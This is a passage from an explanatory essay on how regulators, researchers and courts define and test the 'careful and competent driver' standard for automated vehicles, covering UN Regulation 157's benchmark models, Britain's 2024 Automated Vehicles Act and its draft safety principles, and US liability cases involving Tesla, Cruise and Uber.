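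One of them, developed by Japan's carmakers, uses fixed thresholds. It treats sideways movement of up to 0.375 m from the center of a lane as normal wandering. When a car in the next lane moves further than that, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the two cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds, and reaches the full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

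Suppose a car starts to cut in while traveling 10 m/s (22 mph) slower than the car behind. During the 1.15 seconds before the modelled driver brakes, the gap closes by 11.5 m. Braking to match the other car's speed takes another 9.5 m. If the gap was 25 m at the start, the modelled driver avoids the collision, and an automated car should do the same. If it was 18 m, the modelled driver crashes and the collision counts as unpreventable.

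The other model uses fuzzy logic, which rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a yes-or-no threshold. The model brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a situation is becoming unsafe but no collision is imminent, and at up to 6 m/s² when one is. Its designers wanted it to anticipate trouble as a careful person does.

These numbers determine what counts as careful, but Regulation 157 doesn't explain where the threshold model's values came from. The Japanese carmakers have published some background. UN guidance for a newer, broader regulation leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard and doesn't presume that any one method is best, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

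### How far the model travels before it stops

The threshold model's figures also give a stopping distance. If the car starts at speed *v*, reacts after $t_r$ = 1.15 seconds and takes $t_b$ = 0.6 seconds to build up to full deceleration *a* = 7.6 m/s², it travels

$$d = v\,t_r + \left(v\,t_b - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{6}\right) + \frac{\left(v - \frac{1}{2}a\,t_b\right)^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance covered before braking begins. The part in parentheses is the distance covered while the braking force builds up, and the last term is the distance covered at full braking.

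At 60 km/h (16.67 m/s), the car needs 42.3 m to stop: 19.2 m before it begins to brake, 9.5 m while the braking force builds up and 13.6 m at full braking. The minimum following distance for an automated car at that speed is only 26.7 m, according to the text of the regulation reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site. This shorter gap can still be safe because the vehicle ahead also needs room to stop. If both brake equally hard, the follower needs only the 19.2 m it covers while reacting, which leaves 7.5 m to spare. But 26.7 m is not enough if the vehicle ahead stops dead because it has hit something.

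The same formula gives these distances at speeds more typical of a street near a school.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 5.1 m | 2.5 m | 7.7 m |
| 15 mph | 7.7 m | 4.9 m | 12.6 m |
| 17 mph | 8.7 m | 6.0 m | 14.7 m |
| 25 mph | 12.9 m | 11.5 m | 24.3 m |

Regulation 157 was written for highways, so these figures are only illustrative for a child stepping out between stopped cars, but they show how much the outcome depends on speed. If she appears 10 m ahead, the modelled driver stops in time from 10 mph but not from 15 mph. At 25 mph, the car reaches her before the driver starts to brake.

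### Do the models drive like careful people?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both UN models against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes recorded in an American study that filmed more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual trips over two years. In each near-crash, a slower vehicle abruptly changed lanes in front of the volunteer, who braked hard enough to avoid it.

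For each near-crash, the researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video and other sensor data. They then removed the volunteer's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed until the model being tested took over and began braking. The other vehicle always followed its original path. The researchers could then compare each model with the volunteer who had faced the same emergency.

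The threshold model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements by the other car. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the threshold model was not the competent and careful driver it was meant to represent, and that the fuzzy model seemed too careful. They concluded that both needed substantial improvement before regulators relied on them.

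The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers used only near-crashes. The volunteers had avoided a crash every time, so a model could only match their record or do worse. This probably mattered little, because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Earlier screening had also removed distracted drivers and those who had steered to avoid a crash instead of braking.

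A bigger problem is that nobody established that the volunteers were careful drivers. They had avoided a crash, which is evidence of competence, but a more careful driver might have noticed the other car edging over, slowed down early and never had a near-crash for the study to record. So if the fuzzy model brakes earlier than the volunteers did, that is weak evidence that it is too careful, unless it also brakes when nothing is wrong.

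If a regulator used the threshold model to approve cars, it could pass a car that crashes in situations where ordinary attentive drivers would not. If it used the fuzzy model, it might expect cars to slow down every time a vehicle in the next lane wobbles, which would annoy passengers and could surprise the drivers behind.

### Slowing down before anything happens

A benchmark driver of this kind is modelled only from the moment a conflict begins, at whatever speed the car is already doing. Waymo compared its car with an attentive human in the "same situation", which presumably means driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. The comparison shows that the car reacted better than the model human, but not whether 17 mph was a careful speed, which is what NHTSA's question about appropriate caution concerns.

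Waymo's own figures suggest how much a slightly lower speed would have helped. The distance a car needs to lose speed under steady braking depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6 in the distance it had. A car braking equally hard could have stopped completely in that distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

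If the car had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming she appeared the same distance ahead and the car reacted as quickly. The margin is a little larger still, because a slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect. At 10 mph, even the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model would have stopped in time.

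The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines the standard's two words separately, with "careful" meaning aware of risks in good time and "competent" meaning able to handle a critical moment. By these definitions, the Waymo's braking was highly competent, and the dispute is about whether the car was careful enough. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of simulated tests in general, arguing that they focus on avoiding collisions and neglect good driving as a whole.

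The fuzzy model is designed to anticipate danger, but it calculates risk from a vehicle's position and movement. It cannot do this for a child hidden behind an SUV, whose position and movement are unknown. A careful person would use indirect evidence, such as the time of day, a crossing guard or parents in a queue of cars. The Waymo had just dropped somebody off in front of the school, so its location, at least, was known. Engineers could build a benchmark driver that slows for such cues, but they would first have to decide how much each cue should lower its speed, and a jury might disagree about that.

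Judge Hand's formula is one way to decide whether to slow down. Slowing from 17 mph to 10 over 100 m adds about nine seconds. With the illustrative values used earlier for the rolling stop, $20 an hour for time and $200,000 for an injury, those seconds are worth about 5 cents, so slowing is worthwhile if it prevents at least one injury in about 4 million passes. The true rate is unknown, but the burden was unusually low in this case because the Waymo had no passenger. Slowing could delay only the next customer and any drivers behind.

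Waymo also has a reasonable case. Its car was already going about a third slower than the limit, and a child can run out on any street. If robotaxis had to slow to 10 mph at every hidden gap between stopped cars, they would crawl through most of a city. A jury could decide that 17 mph was careful even with the school nearby. The traffic rules don't settle the matter, because California's ban on speeds greater than is "reasonable or prudent" also applies below the posted limit, so someone would still have to judge whether 17 mph was careful.

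Raters would probably find this kind of caution hard to score, because in Waymo's research benchmark they see what happens next. They would favor a car that approached at 10 mph in a recording where the girl runs out, but they could take a point off the same car for driving too cautiously on an ordinary morning when nobody does. Reasonable care would require the same speed on both mornings, because the driver approaching the queue has the same information each time.

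### What road users expect and what they should expect

Waymo researchers Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider this kind of care in a paper that opens with the first person killed by a car in the United States. On September 13, 1899, Henry Bliss stepped off a streetcar in New York and turned to help his companion. A parked truck had forced a car to drive unusually close to the streetcar, and it hit him. The driver had broken no traffic law and may not have been able to react any better. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that one could still argue the driver should have expected passengers to step out, and slowed before entering the narrow gap. The same argument would apply to a robotaxi approaching a queue of parents' cars at drop-off time.

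The paper proposes the term "Drivership" for good driving and defines it by what road users expect of each other. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others will do, based on experience. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what others ought to do, based on a society's shared principles. Drivership consists mainly of meeting normative expectations, as far as technology and physics allow. It includes some conduct unrelated to safety, such as being considerate to other road users.

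A parent who knew the road in Austin might well have had the empirical expectation that some cars would drive past the stopped bus, but the normative expectation was that all of them would stop. Waymo's faulty software made its cars keep out of the bus's way, a considerate driving habit that can be harmful in the wrong place.

In Santa Monica the expectations are harder to identify. Parents may know that drivers often pass the school at 20 mph and still think they ought to go at 10. Other drivers may consider 17 perfectly respectful. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues provide terms for describing that disagreement but no way to resolve it, and most of the main authors work for a company whose cars would be bound by the answer. A survey could measure either what people expect drivers to do or what they think drivers ought to do, if it asked the right question. Someone who rates a drive as normal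 may only be reporting what drivers usually do, so a preference target built from such ratings could reproduce common practice even if the raters wanted more care.

The distinction resembles the one courts draw between custom and reasonable care, but a normative expectation isn't automatically a legal duty. People may believe that drivers ought to wave thanks, but a driver who doesn't isn't negligent. The law can also limit what a company may do to meet expectations. California requires makers of self-driving cars to certify that their systems are designed to comply with the Vehicle Code, except when departing from it is necessary to enhance safety. A car can slow down for a child without violating the code, and a maker could use the exception to justify crossing a lane line to avoid one.

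Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add *furtherance expectations*, which concern conduct that could improve the road system over time. According to news reports from 1899, streetcar drivers knew the place where Bliss died as the "dangerous stretch" because so many accidents had happened there that summer. A robotaxi company can collect this kind of knowledge far more systematically. It could record every time a child ran into the road near one of its cars and have the whole fleet slow down there at that time of day. No ordinary driver could do this, so a benchmark based on human reactions wouldn't require it. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugs liable for lacking radios that most of their competitors also lacked. An injured child's lawyer could make the same argument against a company that had such records and didn't use them.

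## Britain's careful and competent driver standard

Britain wants to decide how careful a self-driving vehicle must be before it carries anyone, while American regulators are still asking whether a robotaxi that hit a child near a school was cautious enough. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act sets a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally".

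The Act sets separate requirements for travelling legally and safely. A vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard. In judging safety, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

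British drivers already have to meet a standard with almost the same name. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's driving after the event, while the 2024 Act applies a similar test to a machine in advance.

### Who answers for the driving

The user-in-charge is a person in an authorised vehicle who could take over the controls. The Act protects them from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but they must take over when the vehicle issues a valid request. The company behind the vehicle, the authorised self-driving entity, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator deals with problems during the journey. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing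 the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the principles when it authorises vehicles, and a separate regulator will consider them once the vehicles are in use.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured in an accident that a vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove that the vehicle drove carelessly, so British courts may seldom need to define careful driving by a machine in injury claims. That task will probably fall mostly to regulators.

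### Three possible standards

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, lists three standards the Commissions considered. A self-driving vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver.

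The first standard is the closest to reasonable care, because it concerns how the vehicle drives. Taken literally, the second concerns only crashes and blame, so a car that sped past a school every morning would meet that standard as long as it didn't crash. The third is an average, so a vehicle could meet it by driving much better than people do on motorways and somewhat worse around cyclists.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the Secretary of State to publish a standard. The government at the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56 percent of respondents to its consultation supported and 39 percent opposed.

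### Why the draft asks only for equivalence

The Act allows ministers to demand more than careful and competent driving, but the draft principles of June 2026 set that level as the minimum. The Department for Transport argues that this is already better than average driving, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk. It also found no measurable definition of a higher standard. Much of what respondents said a better driver would do matched their descriptions of a careful and competent one. A higher standard would also go beyond new international rules and slow authorisation, delaying any safety benefits.

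A made-up example shows how equivalence could still improve on the average. Suppose people drive carelessly for 10 percent of their miles and are five times as likely to crash on those miles. If the careful driver's crash rate is 1, the average rate is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

A vehicle that only matched the careful driver would therefore crash about 29 percent less often than average. Britain would benefit less if robotaxis mostly took passengers from careful taxi drivers, and might not benefit at all if they took passengers from buses or generated extra trips.

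The consultation cites Waymo's American results as evidence that current vehicles can be safer than the average human driver. Over 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel, Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers. In the example above, a careful driver would achieve the same reduction only if careless driving were nearly 60 times as dangerous as careful driving. If Waymo's comparison is sound, its cars probably exceed the proposed minimum already, and the minimum would allow considerably less safe vehicles.

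### Ten principles and a driving test

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets the target, and because crash figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. If human drivers kill or seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles, then by the rule of thumb used earlier for Tesla's rolling stops, a company would need about 30 million miles without such a crash to show that its vehicles are no worse. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance. The first objection weakens as fleets grow. By late 2025, Waymo's American fleet was driving 30 million miles about every 15 weeks.

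The draft instead describes behavior that an examiner could look for. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road;
2. stay in control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
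8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

Two government agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles in commercial pilots. The department expects this work to support full authorisation later.

The third principle covers potential hazards as well as existing ones. A car approaching a queue of parents outside a school would have to allow for a child it could not yet see, which the benchmark drivers in the UN's Regulation 157 cannot do. But the principle doesn't set a speed, so an examiner would still have to decide whether 17 mph was careful. The draft also doesn't rank the ten principles for cases where they conflict.

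Under the sixth principle, a vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. This protects people whom a target based on rater preferences might leave out. For example, a maker could not justify extra danger to cyclists by showing that passengers were satisfied.

The tenth principle limits the use of custom as evidence. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, or relies on data from them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and "follow traffic rules". A company therefore could not defend rolling stops by showing that most drivers make them. But the principle concerns evidence that a vehicle is safe, and the draft does not prohibit training a planner on raters' scores as long as the resulting vehicle drives carefully and lawfully.

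### Traffic rules and possible exceptions

The first principle explicitly covers speed limits, signs and road markings, and it has no exceptions. In one respect it is stricter for machines than the law is for human drivers, because the Highway Code contains advice as well as legal requirements, and a person who ignores the advice does not automatically commit an offence, although a court may take that into account.

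Some traffic rules have exceptions. For example, a British driver may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. A self-driving car that did the same would be following the law. Cases are harder when the law has no exception, or when a driver relies on the police to overlook a breach.

In their first consultation, in 2018, the Law Commissions asked about three such cases. One was whether an automated vehicle should ever exceed the speed limit within the margin that police tolerate. Under police guidance, officers generally don't penalise a driver in a 30 mph zone until about 35 mph. Another was whether it should mount the pavement, for instance to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass. The third was whether it could ever be acceptable for a vehicle to edge through a crowd, at some risk of injuring a pedestrian who did not move.

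Edging through pedestrians is a difficult case because a car that is strictly cautious can get stuck. If pedestrians know that it will always wait, they lose nothing by walking in front of it, and outside a football ground it might wait for an hour. But a car that creeps forward relies on people noticing it and moving. The risk would fall mostly on those who can't, such as a small child or a blind person, and the seventh principle includes particular consideration for children and disabled people.

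The first principle in the 2026 draft includes none of these exceptions. The Act itself may allow them in rare cases, because it requires only an acceptably low risk of infractions. A car that mounts an empty pavement only to avoid hitting someone might do so once in millions of miles, so its overall risk of an infraction could remain low. A car designed to drive at 34 mph in every 30 mph zone would break the law on most trips. On this reading, the Act could allow a rare breach like the one in *Tedla v. Ellman*, where walking on the lawful side of the road was more dangerous, but not habitual speeding to keep up with traffic.

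### What people in the workshops wanted

The Department for Transport commissioned research into whether the public accepts the standard. For *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, with one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each place. The 84 participants were not a representative sample. They discussed what the standard itself should be, whereas most preference data for driving come from people who score individual drives.

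Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles, and 39 were unsure. Afterwards, 61 of 84 thought so. Some of the increase came from how the organisers presented the phrase. Many participants had assumed it described an average driver, a standard most considered too low. They accepted it once the organisers showed them a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average, as a "golden standard".

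The research report's version of the careful and competent driver standard may be more demanding than the government's proposal. The report recommends criteria that equate the standard with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's consultation describes it as higher than average driving, which a sober and attentive driver of ordinary skill might satisfy. Support for the report's version doesn't necessarily imply support for the government's.

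Participants also disagreed about how many drivers already meet the standard. One said half do, while others thought the standard should mean the top 5 percent. Most drivers in the workshops believed that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. More of today's driving would therefore probably meet a preference target based on drivers' answers than one based on non-drivers' answers.

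The workshops gave some support to both strict and flexible approaches to traffic rules. Urban drivers agreed that an incident-free journey was not enough if the driver had broken rules along the way. By that standard, even a harmless rolling stop would count against the driver. Rural non-drivers' expectations included both following the Highway Code with "no deviation" and sticking to the law "unless avoiding an accident". The second expectation is close to the legal idea of an excused violation. Rural drivers wanted vehicles to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and some worried that rigid obedience would frustrate the people behind and provoke dangerous driving.

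These answers suggest that people often ask for something like reasonable care when they discuss a standard in general. Participants named anticipating hazards, considering others and adjusting to conditions, and most groups also expected obedience to the law. But they judged particular events more harshly than a court might. When the organisers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted mitigating circumstances and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Like Waymo's raters, they judged with hindsight, and a standard based on their verdicts would come close to requiring no crashes.

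The final survey also asked which single kind of evidence people would trust most to show that a vehicle was safe. Independent certification or audit received 35 of the 84 votes, followed by real-world safety outcomes with 16 and comparison with a careful and competent driver with 11. Only six people chose experience from trials, such as user feedback, although some urban drivers liked the idea of aggregated star ratings.

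### The UN, the Netherlands and Germany

A UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same standard, requiring a system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by simulations, track tests and real-world trials. The vehicle must also comply with traffic laws, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

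The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026, but it can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. Under a treaty notice issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier estimate of about a month. The regulation will bind countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members. The forum also approved a parallel text for a wider group that includes the United States and China, where each country decides whether to make it domestic law.

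In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance on how manufacturers should interpret the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would have to account for national differences, and could compare their system with a model driver or assess the system's behavior. Britain's domestic draft is narrower because it bases its principles on behavior.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems. According to the British consultation, it would define a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. In the Leicester workshop, a driving instructor with 22 years' experience similarly suggested using an experienced instructor as the benchmark. Researchers could observe real people who meet either definition as they drive. Both definitions also make clear that the standard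 is well above average, although two examiners could still disagree about the right speed for passing a school.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more explicit about what a vehicle must do when it can continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must put itself in a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The supervisor can judge circumstances that no programmer foresaw, but the vehicle has to wait for a decision, which can be wrong, as the remote agent's was in Austin.

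### Too low or too vague

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, argued in its response that automated vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. Some workshop participants agreed, and one wanted vehicles to be "exceptionally" careful and competent. Earlier research by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

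The government's reply about delay has some merit. If a vehicle is safer than the drivers it would replace, keeping it off the road until it meets a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. But the argument is weaker if vehicles already exceed the minimum, because a higher minimum would then delay only the worse systems. The Act's wording would let ministers raise the standard later, and they must assess the performance of authorised vehicles every year. Several workshop participants expected the benchmark to rise over time.

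Other critics find the phrase too vague. One driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The department answers that behavior can be tested even if nobody can define the phrase exactly.

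That answer is only partly convincing. Courts can work with a vague standard because they apply it to one event whose facts they know, but the Vehicle Certification Agency will have to approve software that may drive millions of miles in situations nobody has described. The ten principles still use words such as "considerate" and "appropriate", so the practical standard will depend on what examiners count as a pass. The department plans to consult on the details of authorisation later.

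The government does not appear to have published its response yet. It intends to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Meanwhile, companies have been testing driverless vehicles in London and hope to carry passengers before the end of 2026. As of October, no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

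The committee doubted that safety studies from American cities would apply to London's complex roads, and had heard of vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. A passenger service in London also needs Transport for London's consent, and Transport for London may consider whether the service fits the Mayor's transport strategy. The committee was also concerned about delays to buses and about vehicles that wheelchair users cannot board, so London could refuse a service even if its cars drove as carefully as any human.

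## How courts and traffic police have judged automated driving

American courts usually judge automated driving only after a vehicle has hurt somebody. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system. Other incidents have led to settlements or to criminal charges against the person behind the wheel. Police have also made a traffic stop where there was no driver to ticket.

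### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

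Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla over the car's design and warnings. They argued that it should have had three more features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes:

- geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
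- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states want the court to undo the judgment or, failing that, cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The Washington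 Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The effect of a three-to-one limit on punitive damages depends on which compensatory damages the court counts. The Chamber's brief counts only Tesla's $42.6 million, which makes the punitive award almost five times the compensatory damages. On that basis, the limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. But if $42.6 million was 33 percent of the victims' losses, the full losses were about $129 million. Three times that is well above the $200 million punitive award, so the limit would not reduce it.

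The Chamber's strongest point, on causation, is that geofencing might not have prevented the crash. McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. With Autopilot off, he might still have dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' best reply is that people take more risks when they think the car is driving. McGee said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

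The brief also argues, less convincingly, that none of the three features was customary or widely available in 2019. General Motors had been selling a system called Super Cruise since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Some carmakers had the technology and others didn't, much as with the tugs' radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Florida law does require jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, but that term means what engineers knew how to do, which can be well ahead of custom.

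The jury judged Tesla's design and warnings. It didn't decide whether Autopilot had driven as a careful person would, because McGee was the legal driver. He bore the other 67 percent of the fault, and a robotaxi would have no human driver to bear that share. The verdict also doesn't bind other juries, and two in California had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### Two tests for a defective design

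Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform "as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

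The consumer-expectations test resembles a preference target because the standard comes from the people who buy and use the product. Tesla's rolling stop shows how this test and the risk-utility test can lead to different results. A car that rolled through an empty junction did what its owner expected. Under the risk-utility test, the alternative design is a full stop, and leaving it out is unreasonable if the extra injuries outweigh the time saved, whatever the owner expected.

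Expectations also depend on marketing. Calling a system Full Self-Driving may lead buyers to expect a car that needs little help, and the company may then have to meet that expectation in court. A company could also face a lower standard by persuading everyone to expect very little, without making its car any safer. The Chamber argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 knew they had to watch the road and wouldn't have expected the car to take back control while they were steering and accelerating. Like a panel of passengers, a test based on buyers' expectations can leave out people such as Benavides and Angulo, who had bought nothing from Tesla.

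This test still differs from a survey. Jurors have to decide what an ordinary consumer would expect, but nobody has to poll consumers. A rater only has to report her own judgment.

The risk-utility test is closer to Judge Hand's formula, but it applies to a design and therefore to every car that shares it. Take automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber warns that such a system may brake for phantom threats and cause a collision with the car behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million cars have the feature. Each year it prevents 20 serious crashes that would have cost $1 million each, and its false alarms cause 300 minor collisions that cost $20,000 each. The net benefit is

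$$20 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 300 \times \$20{,}000 = \$14{,}000{,}000$$

or $14 per car per year. If the feature costs less than that, leaving it out is hard to defend. If false alarms cause 1,000 collisions instead of 300, the benefit disappears. In a real trial, each side's experts would dispute every one of these numbers.

### Jurors and raters

Jurors and raters both judge another party's driving. Waymo's raters use a list of faults with a fixed point deduction for each, while jurors get legal instructions that use words such as "reasonable" instead of points. Waymo's method produces more consistent answers, but its fixed deductions don't account for how much danger a fault created, which jurors can consider.

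Jurors also see different evidence from raters. A rater sees a few seconds of recorded driving, while jurors hear witnesses and rival experts testify and answer questions from opposing lawyers. A recording of the Key Largo crash would show a car running a stop sign, but not that federal investigators had urged Tesla and other makers in 2017 to restrict driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for, the kind of fact that makes a harm foreseeable.

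Jurors also deliberate together, and in federal civil trials their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. The annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* worked alone, and researchers combined their answers statistically. A juror who notices a pedestrian the others missed can tell them before they decide, while an annotator who notices the same thing can only cast a minority vote. But Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries and found that, after discussion, groups tended to award more punitive damages than their median member had favored beforehand. This gives more reason for caution about the $200 million figure than about the finding of fault.

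Like Waymo's raters, jurors judge with hindsight, because they know from the first day that somebody was hurt. They are legally required to set that aside, but it is difficult to estimate how likely a death seemed beforehand once they know it happened. Raters see many drives that end well, while a jury almost never hears about the thousands of trips on which the same design caused no trouble. Unlike raters who only compare two clips, jurors must decide whether conduct was careful enough, and they can divide the blame.

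Verdicts also come slowly. The Miami jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and jurors don't have to explain which of the three missing features mattered most. Companies can settle the cases they expect to lose. An engineer learning reasonable care from verdicts alone would have few, unrepresentative examples, mostly about software that nobody uses anymore.

### Nilsson v. General Motors

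One early plaintiff, Oscar Nilsson, did ask a court to judge the driving itself. In December 2017 he was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco near a Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was testing in autonomous mode, with a backup driver at the wheel. Nilsson said that the car began to change lanes, he rode forward, and it veered back into him and knocked him down. GM said that the car abandoned the lane change because the gap in the next lane had closed. GM also said that Nilsson had been riding between two lanes of cars, and that he moved into the Bolt's lane and touched the car's side as it was returning to the center. The car was going about 12 mph and the motorcycle about 17.

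In *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), Nilsson made a single claim, negligence, based on how the car had driven. His lawyers could have claimed that the design was defective, but they would then have needed experts to propose a better way of planning lane changes. To decide negligence, jurors would have considered whether a careful driver returning to a lane would have checked for a motorcyclist alongside, which most of them could judge from experience.

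The parties settled within months, so no court ruled on whether Nilsson's claim was sound. GM could have argued that a car owes nobody a duty of care, and that only the engineers who designed it and the backup driver who was supervising it could have been negligent. On that view, Nilsson's claim would be about design or supervision.

### Charges against the person behind the wheel

Prosecutors have concentrated on the humans assigned to supervise the automated systems. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also found serious faults in Uber's system, which was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system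 detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years' probation.

In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic at 74 mph. Both people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, died. Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

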